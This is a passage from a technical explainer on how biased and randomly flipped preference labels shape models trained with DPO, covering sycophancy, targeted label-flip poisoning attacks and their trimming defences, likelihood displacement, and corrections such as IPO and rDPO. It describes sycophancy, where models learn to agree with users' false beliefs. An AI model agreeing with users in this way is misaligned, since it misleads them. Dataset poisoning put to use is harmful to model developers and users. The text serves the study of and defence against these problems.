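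| Pair and labels | Labels favouring A | Margin for A | Odds of A to B at β = 1 | Odds of A to B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better by 1, careful labels | 73% | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,026 to 1 |
| A better by 1, 20% random flips | 64% | 0.57 | 1.8 to 1 | 297 to 1 |
| A better by 1, bonus of 1.5 for B | 38% | −0.5 | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 148 |
| Equally good, careful labels | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
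| Equally good, 20% random flips | 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Equally good, bonus of 1.5 for B | 18% | −1.5 | 1 to 4.5 | 1 to 3.3 million |

At β = 1, a model that starts from even odds gives each answer as often as annotators choose it. The smaller β is, the more often the model gives the majority's choice. In the biased case, 38% of the labels still favour seeing a doctor, but at β = 0.1 the model recommends it less than 1% of the time.

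Random flips affect behaviour less as β falls. At β = 0.1, the model trained on flipped labels still gives the accurate answer 99.7% of the time, because a reward margin of 0.57 is large relative to β. When β is this small, behaviour depends mainly on which response has the higher learned reward, and only the bonus changes that.

When two responses are equally good, random flips have no preference to weaken. The bonus for agreement still has its full effect, so annotators prefer the agreeing response 82% of the time. A modest bias decides comparisons between answers of similar quality, and many real comparisons are of this kind.

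Real datasets contain both bias and random noise. If 20% of the biased labels also flip at random, the margin for A moves from −0.5 to −0.30. The noise weakens the preference, as it would a correct one, but the model still prefers the wrong response.

The calculation understates the harm that random flips do in practice. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the noise rate can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%. With limited data, a model can fit individual flipped labels instead of averaging over them.

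### How close real training comes

Ferrara and colleagues tested DPO with biases of known size. They took 7,177 response pairs from a public dataset and signed most of them with first names that earlier studies had classed as typical of women or men and of black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs, choosing by quality plus a personal bonus for each kind of name. Both bonuses averaged about 1. The names stand in for any feature unrelated to quality, so the experiment does not measure human prejudice.

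Two models, one with 0.5 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion, were trained using DPO with β = 0.1. The probability that the smaller model put on women's names rose from 50% to 96%, and the probability it put on names typical of black people rose from 52% to 99%. The results for the larger model were almost the same.

These shifts are large but fall well short of the optimum. In pairs that differed only in the name, the favoured name won with log-odds of 0.95 for women's names and 0.70 for names typical of black people. At β = 0.1, the optimum would multiply the odds by roughly 13,000 and 1,100. Training the smaller model multiplied them by about 27 and 100. Contrary to the formula, the odds grew more for names typical of black people, where the recorded preference was weaker.

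Training length explains at least part of the gap. In a separate run, the team calculated the exact shift in log-odds that would return the biased model to an even split, then trained it towards that target. After 1,000 steps, the usual length of their runs, the model had moved about two thirds of the way. The formula exp(b/β) is best read as the value that training moves towards, and it overstates the bias of a model that stops early.

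Results from real annotators are less regular. The team also used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 comparisons. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators preferred the longer one 73% of the time. They preferred responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain ones almost as often. After DPO, the average length of the smaller model's answers rose by 96 tokens, from 289. Its use of Markdown rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the variation between training runs.

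Nevertheless, the smaller model had learned something about formatting. Its implied rewards predicted the annotators' choices 6.6 percentage points more accurately on pairs that differed in Markdown than on pairs that did not. A bias can therefore be present in the learned margins but barely visible in the answers. Markdown differed in only 26% of judgements, compared with 59% for length, which may partly explain why it had less effect on behaviour.

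### When optimisation increases sycophancy

A real model can agree with a user in many ways, some much better than others, and the same is true of corrections. Shapira and colleagues worked out what then decides whether optimisation makes agreement more or less common. They considered prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and let g equal 1 if a response endorses it and 0 otherwise. In DPO's notation (their β is the inverse of DPO's), the change in the model's rate of agreement is

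$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here r is the reward learned from the labels, including any bias, and π* is the best policy for that reward. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that responses that agree tend to have larger values of exp(r/β).

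Since g is either 0 or 1, the right-hand side simplifies to p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z(x), where p is the share of the reference policy's responses that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the worked example with β = 1, the learned rewards are 1 for A and 1.5 for B, which gives a change of 0.25 × (4.48 − 2.72)/3.60, or 0.12. The share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 62%, which matches the odds of 1 to 1.6 in the table.

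The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference policy almost never agrees, so a model that strongly favours the correct answer has some protection, though how much depends on β. If the reference policy gave B only 1% of the time, the same biased labels would raise that to 1.6% at β = 1, but to 60% at β = 0.1.

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. This difference in averages is easier to measure and to trace back to the labels than the exact condition, but when β is small it can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

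Suppose that every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections are curt and have a reward of 0, and the tenth is excellent and has a reward of 3. Agreement then has the higher average reward, since corrections average 0.3. Starting from an even split, the model would agree 53% of the time at β = 5 but only 15% of the time at β = 0.5, where the optimum concentrates on the excellent corrections. A few unusually persuasive agreeing answers could instead shift the optimum towards agreement. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 gives an exponent of 10, so average rewards are a poor guide to DPO's optimum at that setting.

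Shapira and colleagues then connect the mean gap to annotators' choices between an agreeing and a correcting response, the only comparisons that can create it. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the gap equals the average log-odds with which annotators prefer the agreeing response in these pairs. The gap can therefore be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons, if a few agreeing responses are so bad that they almost never win.

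Annotators who reward agreement favour whatever the user believes, so balancing a dataset between opposing views does not remove the bias. If half the users say a policy works and half say it fails, the model will learn to agree with both groups.

### Evidence from reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's answer. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to be accurate in the other 64. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

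On roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than responses that corrected the user. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?". The bigger reward models did no better than the smallest. Corrections scored higher on average on the remaining 60–70% of prompts, so these reward models do not generally prefer agreement.

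The estimate has weaknesses that could make it too high or too low. The instructions to agree may have produced a warmer or more assertive style, and the team did not control for tone or length. Not every prompt contained a clear falsehood. One was a question about the model's favourite colour that suggested blue, which has no obvious correction.

A second experiment tested whether the mean gap predicts behaviour. A model generated N responses to each prompt, and a reward model selected the one with the highest score. This procedure, best-of-N sampling, favours high-reward responses more strongly as N grows. As N increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. The team had measured the gap on responses from a different model, so the gap predicted behaviour outside the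 data used to measure it. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

### Which results carry over to DPO

The theory also applies to DPO, with some loss of predictive power. Lamparth and colleagues show that a policy trained with DPO is always the optimum for its own implied reward. The covariance formula therefore applies to it. But the implied reward r is β times the logarithm of the trained probability over the reference probability, so exp(r/β) is the ratio of the two probabilities. A positive covariance between agreement and that ratio means only that the trained model agrees more than the reference policy did, so the formula describes a change that training has already made.

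The link from labels to rewards is more useful because a developer can check it before training. The developer would take the pairs in which one response agrees with a false belief and the other corrects it, then calculate the log-odds that annotators chose the response that agrees. This figure indicates the direction of the mean gap, though the same warning about small β applies.

The 30–40% share was measured in three reward models. It does not estimate how often a DPO model's implied reward favours agreement, which would depend on the preference pairs used to train the model. Best-of-N sampling also differs from DPO because it selects among finished responses without changing the model. The measurements are more directly relevant to DPO when a reward model supplies the labels, as in the online training of Ministral 3.

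### If the Bradley–Terry model fails

The Bradley–Terry model requires the log-odds of preference to add up. If they are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. Both kinds of label error can break this rule, even if careful judgements would satisfy it.

With 20% random flips, the two margins of 1 shrink to 0.57 each, but the margin of 2 shrinks to 0.99 instead of the 1.14 that the other two add up to. No set of rewards fits all three margins, so DPO can only approximate them. The flip formula is exact only when each pair can have its own margin. The mismatch is a minor problem for datasets with two responses per prompt and a larger one for datasets that rank several.

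Annotators with different biases cause a similar problem. Suppose half give agreeing responses a bonus of 3 and half give them none, so the average bonus is 1.5. Together, they choose the agreeing one of two equally good responses only 73% of the time, as they would if everyone had a bonus of 0.98. The difference arises because a strongly biased annotator still has only one vote per comparison. In the experiment with names, one group of annotators leaned against names typical of black people, and the votes corresponded to a shared bonus of 0.70, although the average was 1.13.

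When the assumption fails, even the direction of the effect can be uncertain. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which annotators favour agreement by 0.32 in average log-odds, while the best-fitting rewards favour correction by 0.07. They also prove that the mean gap must be positive if the annotators' average preference for agreement is above 0.33 in log-odds, which corresponds to choosing agreement about 58% of the time. This result applies when all the preference probabilities, recorded and fitted, lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted ones are wrong by 3 percentage points on average.

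*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes DPO's optimum without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. The implied reward then depends on how often each response appears among the preferred and the rejected responses. The result can therefore depend on which responses are compared, as well as on how annotators judge them. DPO and RLHF agree when the Bradley–Terry model holds, but can otherwise produce very different policies.

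### If the model cannot represent the optimum

The formula exp(b/β) also assumes that training can raise the probability of every agreeing response by the same factor without changing the relative probabilities of the other responses. A real language model uses the same parameters for many responses, so training may not be able to do this exactly.

Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO selects, from the reward functions the model can express, the one whose preference probabilities are closest to those in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. When the model can express the annotators' reward exactly, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, two developers whose annotators have identical preferences can get different models because they collected different numbers of each comparison.

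A bonus for agreement in the labels could therefore have a larger effect on some topics than others, or spread to features that share parameters with agreement, such as a warm tone. It could also have less effect than the formula predicts if the model has no easy way to express the preference. The direction and size of these errors depend on the model and dataset, and unlimited data would not remove them.

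### If the data do not cover the responses

DPO's loss depends only on responses that appear in the preference pairs. Suppose the dataset has unlimited comparisons of A and B, but none that include a third response C, which tells the tired user that they are seriously ill. The reference policy gives C a probability of 0.1%. With the biased labels and β = 1, the loss is lowest when B is 1.6 times as likely as A. A policy that gives A 38% and B 62% minimises the loss, and so does one that gives A 3.8%, B 6.2% and C 90%.

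Unlike DPO, RLHF calculates the KL penalty on the model's own responses, so a policy that often answered C would incur a large penalty for departing from the reference policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO has no performance guarantee if the data cover only policies close to the reference, and notes that DPO can produce responses outside the range of the reference policy. In practice, a DPO model starts from the reference policy and trains for a limited time, so a jump to 90% is unlikely.

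Gaps in coverage also affect how the model learns the annotators' bias. If every pair compares two agreeing responses or two corrections, the annotators' bonus for agreement cancels and has no direct effect on the loss. The bias enters through pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correction. If a dataset has few such pairs on medical questions, for example, the model's agreement on those questions depends on how it generalises from other topics.

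## Why can a small share of biased labels have a large effect?

With unlimited data, a bias matters only to the extent that it shifts the average recorded preference. Real datasets are finite, and most pairs have a single label, so a few hundred labels can be nearly all the evidence a model gets on some question. The model can also fit individual labels too closely, or generalise from them to responses that nobody compared.

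### Some labels have more leverage than others

The effect of one flipped label is easiest to calculate for a log-linear policy. This is a simplified model in which a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector ψ(x, y), describes each response, and training adjusts only the weights θ on those features:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)\big)$$

Let v be the feature difference between the preferred and the rejected response. With the correct label, the pair's gradient is −βσ(−m)v, where m is the margin. Swapping the label changes it to βσ(m)v. The weights σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to one, so the flip shifts the gradient by

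$$\beta\sigma(m)\,v + \beta\sigma(-m)\,v = \beta v$$

Flipping a label causes the same shift at every point in training, because the shift doesn't depend on the margin. At the start of training, the flip removes a pull of 0.5 in the right direction and adds one of 0.5 in the wrong direction, for a total shift of 1. At a margin of 3, it removes a pull of 0.05 and adds one of 0.95, which also makes a total of 1.

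The size of the shift is β times the length of v. Flipping the label on a pair of very different responses therefore changes much more than flipping it on a pair of near-duplicates, which has almost no effect. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the size of this shift to design defences against someone who deliberately corrupts a dataset.

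The direction of the shifts matters as well as their size. Suppose 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and in each pair one response is one unit more agreeable than the other. If the flips are random and the preferred response is equally likely to be the more or the less agreeable one, most of the shifts along that feature cancel, leaving about 32 units (the square root of 1,000). If every flip favours the more agreeable response, the shifts add up to 1,000 units.

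Yang and colleagues measured the difference on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit posts, using features from a small text-embedding model. They flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real corruption. They calculated the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels, across 100 candidate responses per prompt.

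Random flips produced a distance of 0.041 from the clean policy. Flipping the same number of labels in the highest-scoring pairs produced 0.155, nearly four times as much. A targeted attack, which selects flips to steer the model towards a policy the attacker has chosen, produced 0.289. These distances do not measure how bad the new responses are.

### Removing the pairs with the most leverage

The score β‖v‖ is the same whichever response the label favours, so a developer can calculate it from corrupted data without knowing which labels are wrong. The first defence, trimming, removes the K highest-scoring pairs, where K is the largest number of flips the developer wants to guard against. A softer version keeps those pairs but reduces their weight, with larger reductions for higher scores.

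Trimming has two costs, which the paper bounds separately. Discarding clean pairs biases the gradient, and some flipped pairs may survive. If N is the number of pairs, s₍ⱼ₎ the j-th highest score and δ the highest score left after trimming, the trimmed gradient differs from the clean one by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{discarded clean pairs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving flips}}$$

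This holds for every choice of K flips, even one made by an attacker who knows the defence. If training stays in a region where the loss has curvature of at least μ, the final weights differ from the clean ones by at most this amount divided by μ, however long training lasts. Without that curvature, the difference could grow at every step.

The bound does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. The same reasoning limits the gradient shift in undefended DPO to the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, and the trimmed bound includes all of that sum. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether trimming helps. The table gives the distance from the clean policy after flipping 30% of the labels. The penalty in the lower rows is an extra term that pulls the weights towards the reference policy.

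| Training method | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trimming works very well when the flipped labels are exactly in the part of the data it removes. The remaining distance of 0.018 is the same as after trimming 30% of a clean dataset, so it comes entirely from the loss of data. Soft trimming on clean data led to a distance of 0.007.

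The targeted attack is harder to stop. Trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and also discarded informative clean pairs, so it did worse than plain DPO. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, which by itself cut the distance from 0.289 to 0.130. But the penalty moves the policy by 0.069 even when every label is correct, a larger shift than random flips cause in plain DPO. A loss designed to correct random flips did best on those (0.010) and worst under the targeted attack (1.079).

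The team also ran the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. These runs compared policies on only two responses per prompt, so the distances are on a different scale. With 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO ended 0.071 to 0.120 from the clean policy, and trimming with the penalty reduced this to between 0.030 and 0.071. With 5% flipped, trimming with the penalty ended further from the clean policy (0.024 to 0.039) than plain DPO did (0.010 to 0.015).

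The damage to plain DPO was roughly proportional to the share of flipped labels. On Stanford Human Preferences, it rose from 0.015 with 5% of labels flipped to 0.110 with 30% flipped. Leverage explains why some flips do several times as much damage as others, but it didn't give a small share of flips a large effect in these runs.

This defence is weaker against annotators' biases than against an attack. The score measures how much two responses differ, but not in which direction. If annotators use agreement as a tie-breaker between similar responses, the pairs have low scores, so trimming keeps them. In a full language model, the gradient shift from flipping a label also changes as the parameters change, so scores calculated before training can become outdated. Beyond log-linear policies, the team reports only preliminary tests on a small nonlinear model.

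### One label per pair

Suppose 80% of annotators would prefer response A. With many labels for the pair, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference for A. With one label, the dataset records a preference of either 100% or 0%, which no finite margin can match. The loss is 0.049 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6, and it keeps falling as the margin grows.

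Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* why β can't prevent this. A larger β normally keeps the model closer to the reference policy, but an infinite margin requires the rejected response's probability to fall to zero at any β. In the example, one label in five favours B, and a model that fits such a label optimally never gives the answer most people prefer.

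This gives a biased label more influence than it has in the unlimited-data formulas, which average it with other labels for the same two responses. In a dataset with one label per pair, there are no other labels to average, and no rejected response has ever won a comparison.

The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives each pair a finite target. If h is the difference between the two log-ratios (so that DPO's margin is βh), the IPO loss for a pair is

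$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss rises again if h goes past its target, and a larger β moves that target closer to zero. The original loss has a target of one half for βh. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses a target of 1 instead, which gives the same target for h as halving β in the original formula.

When many annotators label the same two responses, A and B, and a share P prefers A, the IPO loss is lowest at h = (2P − 1)/(2β). The table compares the odds of A to B at each method's optimum when the reference policy gives both equally often.

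| Labels | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, 73% for A | 2.7 to 1 | 22,026 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Many, biased, 38% for A | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 148 | 1 to 1.1 | 1 to 3.4 |
| One, for A | no limit | no limit | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| One, for B | no limit | no limit | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 148 |

IPO limits how far any label can move the model, but biased labels still move it in the wrong direction, and B is still the more likely answer. A model trained with IPO also learns less from correct labels at the same β, so part of IPO's protection comes from learning less overall.

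The paper's evidence comes from toy problems with three or four possible responses. In one problem, each pair among three responses had a single label, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. DPO gave all the probability to the top response at every β tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

A language model has far more responses to choose from, but it can't fit each pair separately because all pairs share the same parameters. Similar pairs with correct labels therefore counteract a mislabelled pair. Developers also stop training early, as with Olmo 3, which was trained on a single pass through the data. Without these limits, training would push the margins towards infinity. Random flips cause this kind of overfitting as much as biased labels do. A consistent bias does more damage because similar pairs repeat the same error instead of counteracting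 it.

### Why DPO makes responses longer

Methods such as DPO do not sample new responses from the model during training, as Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) note in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*. The preference pairs therefore affect responses outside the dataset only through the model's shared parameters, and there are no labels on those responses to correct the model if it generalises badly.

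Length is a familiar example. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues for the finding that models become more verbose after DPO, as they do after RLHF. Models can learn this from the labels, which tend to favour longer responses. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected responses in four collections of preference data, two of them labelled by GPT-4. On average, the preferred responses were longer by 13% in UltraFeedback, 20% in votes from Chatbot Arena and 36% in comparisons from the AlpacaEval benchmark.

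Such a difference can make answers much longer through only a small change in the model. A language model writes one token at a time and can end its response at any point. Suppose, as a simplification, that it ends with a probability of 1 in 300 after each token, which gives an average length of 300 tokens. If the longer response is usually labelled as preferred, training lowers that probability. A fall to 1 in 400 is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it raises the average length to 400 tokens on every prompt, including those where annotators would have wanted a short answer.

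The form of the loss also pushes the model towards longer responses. A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so an increase of 0.01 per token adds 5 for a response of 500 tokens but only 1 for a response of 100. This makes the margin easier to increase when the preferred response is long. The length-normalised loss used for Olmo 3 removes this advantage, but it doesn't remove the annotators' preference for length from the labels.

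The more recent MultiPref experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, in which the smaller model's answers grew by a third, points the same way.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response if it lowers that of the rejected response faster. The lost probability must then go to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and investigates where the probability goes.

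In the first and simplest experiment, each run trained a model on one prompt with one-word responses. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and "No" was labelled as better than "Never". In a model with 1 billion parameters, training reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

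A small share of biased labels can have a large effect because of how a model represents words. Each word has a vector, and a word's score depends on how well its vector matches the model's internal state. Training moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

Suppose the vectors had a single dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.2. "No" minus "Never" is 0.2, which points towards "Yes". Moving the state by 0.2 raises the score of "Yes" by 0.2 and lowers the scores of "No" by 0.2 and "Never" by 0.24. "No" gains on "Never", as training on the label is meant to achieve, but "Yes" gains on both. The same can happen in real models, which have thousands of dimensions, when two responses share most of their meaning.

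Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and an automated judge marked each one as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models also refused less often on test prompts.

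Training went wrong here without bad labels, as it did in the example by Gopalan and colleagues. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the outcome did not depend on a flaw in the tie-breaking reward model.

Displacement still matters for biased labels, because a small bias most easily decides the label when two responses are similar, and such pairs displace the most probability. The team measured similarity with a score based on the model's internal representations of the two responses. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares.

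This advice conflicts with trimming, which discards the pairs whose responses differ most and keeps near-duplicates. The filter against displacement does roughly the opposite. The two scores are not identical, and nobody has shown that either filter undoes the other's benefit, but a developer who trims to protect against flipped labels could be left with the pairs most prone to displacement. The similarity score also needs adjusting for length, because otherwise it tends to discard pairs in which the rejected response is longer, which would leave a dataset that favours long answers.

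IPO does not prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO in the one-word experiments, as their theory predicts for any loss that depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. IPO's finite target limits how far that difference grows, but it does not determine which responses gain probability.

Displacement can be harmless. If probability moves from one good answer to a paraphrase of it, users may never notice. DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, which suggests that harmless displacement is common. The refusal experiment was a hard case because two refusals are very similar and the alternative to both was compliance.

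### A format bias from less than 1% of the data

Zhang and colleagues provide striking evidence that a few biased pairs can matter. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback in which one response clearly outscored the other, and removed every pair that contained the format they were studying, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs whose responses differed only in that format, always labelling the formatted response as preferred. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each mixture.

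The evaluation used 200 new pairs per format that also differed only in formatting. An unbiased reward model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but increases of 20 or 30 points are not. The 0.70% mixture contained at most about 500 biased pairs.

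The experiment's design explains much of the effect. The team had removed all other pairs with the format, so the added 0.70% supplied all the direct evidence about it. Those labels all favoured the same side of the format difference, and nothing else in the pairs could account for the preference. A bias's share of the whole dataset is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Its share of the pairs that differ in the relevant feature, here 100%, is more informative.

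Ordinary datasets usually contain counterexamples, such as a badly written answer with bold headings that loses to a good plain one. These would counteract the added pairs, so the same 0.70% would probably have less effect in an unfiltered dataset. The experiment is most relevant to rare features. For example, if a dataset has only a few hundred pairs in which the user states a false medical belief, the handful of people who labelled them could determine how the model handles such beliefs.

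The reward models then labelled training data for language models. In the first test, Llama-3-8B-it generated five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst responses to each prompt were used for DPO. All the resulting models used more bold text and lists than before DPO, even the one whose reward model was trained without biased pairs. Adding bold pairs to the reward model's training data increased bold text further, and adding both bold and list pairs increased both formats.

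In this test, Zhang and colleagues labelled all of the DPO data with reward models trained on at least 1.4% biased pairs, rather than putting the biased pairs directly into a DPO dataset. A small bias in one dataset therefore became a consistent bias in another, much larger one. The result does not prove that 0.70% of biased pairs corrupts a DPO model.

### Is DPO more fragile than RLHF?

Under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF learn the same policy even when the labels are biased, so any difference in how sensitive they are to that bias must come from limited data and imperfect training.

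Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone than DPO to overfitting preference labels. When a pair has only one label, the best-fitting reward difference is infinite for both methods. But developers regularise RLHF's reward models, so in practice their scores stay finite and underfit the labels. With a finite reward, the KL penalty keeps the final policy closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. Unlike DPO, RLHF also applies its KL penalty to the model's own responses, so the penalty covers responses outside the dataset.

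The first of these points is an argument about mechanism. The paper's experiments compare DPO with IPO, not with RLHF. Practitioners can also use the usual tools against overfitting, such as early stopping, with DPO.

Other evidence suggests that RLHF can make a bias worse. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both format biases to train the same starting model in three ways: DPO on one fixed set of responses, iterative DPO with new responses in each of three rounds, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. With the same number of prompts, iterative DPO and PPO produced more bold text and lists than ordinary DPO. Iterative DPO reached the same level after 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after 60,000.

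Their explanation is that a model which keeps generating new responses keeps finding what the reward model scores highly, and adding formatting is easier than improving content. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so it can exploit a bias only as far as those responses reveal it. But iterative DPO also replaced its reference policy after each round, which let the model move further from where it began and could account for part of the difference.

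Correcting one bias through the reward can also cause unexpected problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Neither of the last two changes appeared without the penalty. This shows how a correction can go wrong in RLHF, but not how RLHF responds to biased labels. Their theory predicts the same problem for DPO.

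Zhang and colleagues tested existing models on pairs that differed only in format. A conventional reward model preferred bold text 95.5% of the time, while the implied reward of Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, did so 37.5% of the time. However, the two models were trained on different data, and the preference for bold text is weak in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr. The difference may therefore come entirely from the labels, which limits what the comparison can show about DPO.

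The results suggest that DPO has less protection than RLHF against fitting scattered wrong labels and against unintended changes in responses outside the data. However, once RLHF's reward model has learned a consistent bias, reinforcement learning can exploit that bias further than a single round of DPO would. Online DPO with a reward model has the same weakness.

A proper test would use the same dataset, with the same biased pairs, to train one policy with DPO and another through a reward model, then compare their behaviour. The format experiment used biased pairs only to train the reward models, so every policy, including those trained with DPO, learned the bias through a reward model.

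## Which corrections work when labels are flipped at random?

Random flips shrink every preference by a known formula, so a developer who knows the flip rate can in principle correct for them. The simplest corrections do this with a single rate for the whole dataset. Later methods don't need the rate. They assume that a partly trained model's predictions are usually right, so a label that strongly contradicts them is probably wrong. Researchers mostly test both kinds of correction by reversing a random share of the labels in a public dataset.

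### Corrections that use a known flip rate

Let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be DPO's loss on a pair as labelled, ℓ(−m) its loss on the same pair with the label reversed, and ε the developer's estimate of the flip rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, mixes the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 counts each label as 80% evidence for the recorded preference and 20% for the opposite one. DPO's pull towards the recorded response changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − ε. This pull reaches zero when the margin m is 1.39 and reverses above that, so a single label no longer drives the margin towards infinity.

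But smoothing shrinks the preference further instead of undoing the flips. Suppose careful annotators prefer A 73% of the time and flips reduce this to 64%. With ε = 0.2, cDPO's optimum is 58%. Liang and colleagues prove that cDPO tolerates flips only at ε = 0.5. At that setting, the optimal margin is zero for every pair, so the model learns nothing.

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

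$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

An example shows why this is unbiased. If a pair's correct label favours A and the model gives A a margin of 1, DPO's loss is 0.31 with the correct label and 1.31 with the reversed one. When 20% of labels are flipped at random, the rDPO loss is −0.02 if the label is correct and 1.65 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, which is DPO's loss on the correct label.

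The average stays at 0.31 for any flip rate below one half, but the two values move apart as the divisor 1 − 2ε approaches zero. The last column shows roughly how many times as many pairs rDPO needs as DPO would need with clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive this factor, 1/(1 − 2ε)², for log-linear policies when the data cover the features well.

| Flip rate | Loss if the label survives | Loss if it flips | Data needed |
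|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.02 | 1.65 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | −0.44 | 2.06 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | −1.69 | 3.31 | 25 times |
| 45% | −4.19 | 5.81 | 100 times |

At one half, the formula divides by zero.

When each pair has only one label, rDPO's correction also worsens the overfitting that cDPO reduces. Its pull on the margin m is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), which at ε = 0.2 stays above one third however large m becomes.

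In the first test of rDPO, a small language model continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. When trained on the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. The team had kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, so every original label was correct. rDPO did little better than DPO on UltraFeedback, whose original labels may include errors. Liang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels there, trained models based on Mistral-7B, and compared them with an older OpenAI model. The win rates were 83.2% for rDPO, 82.7% for DPO and 58.9% for cDPO.

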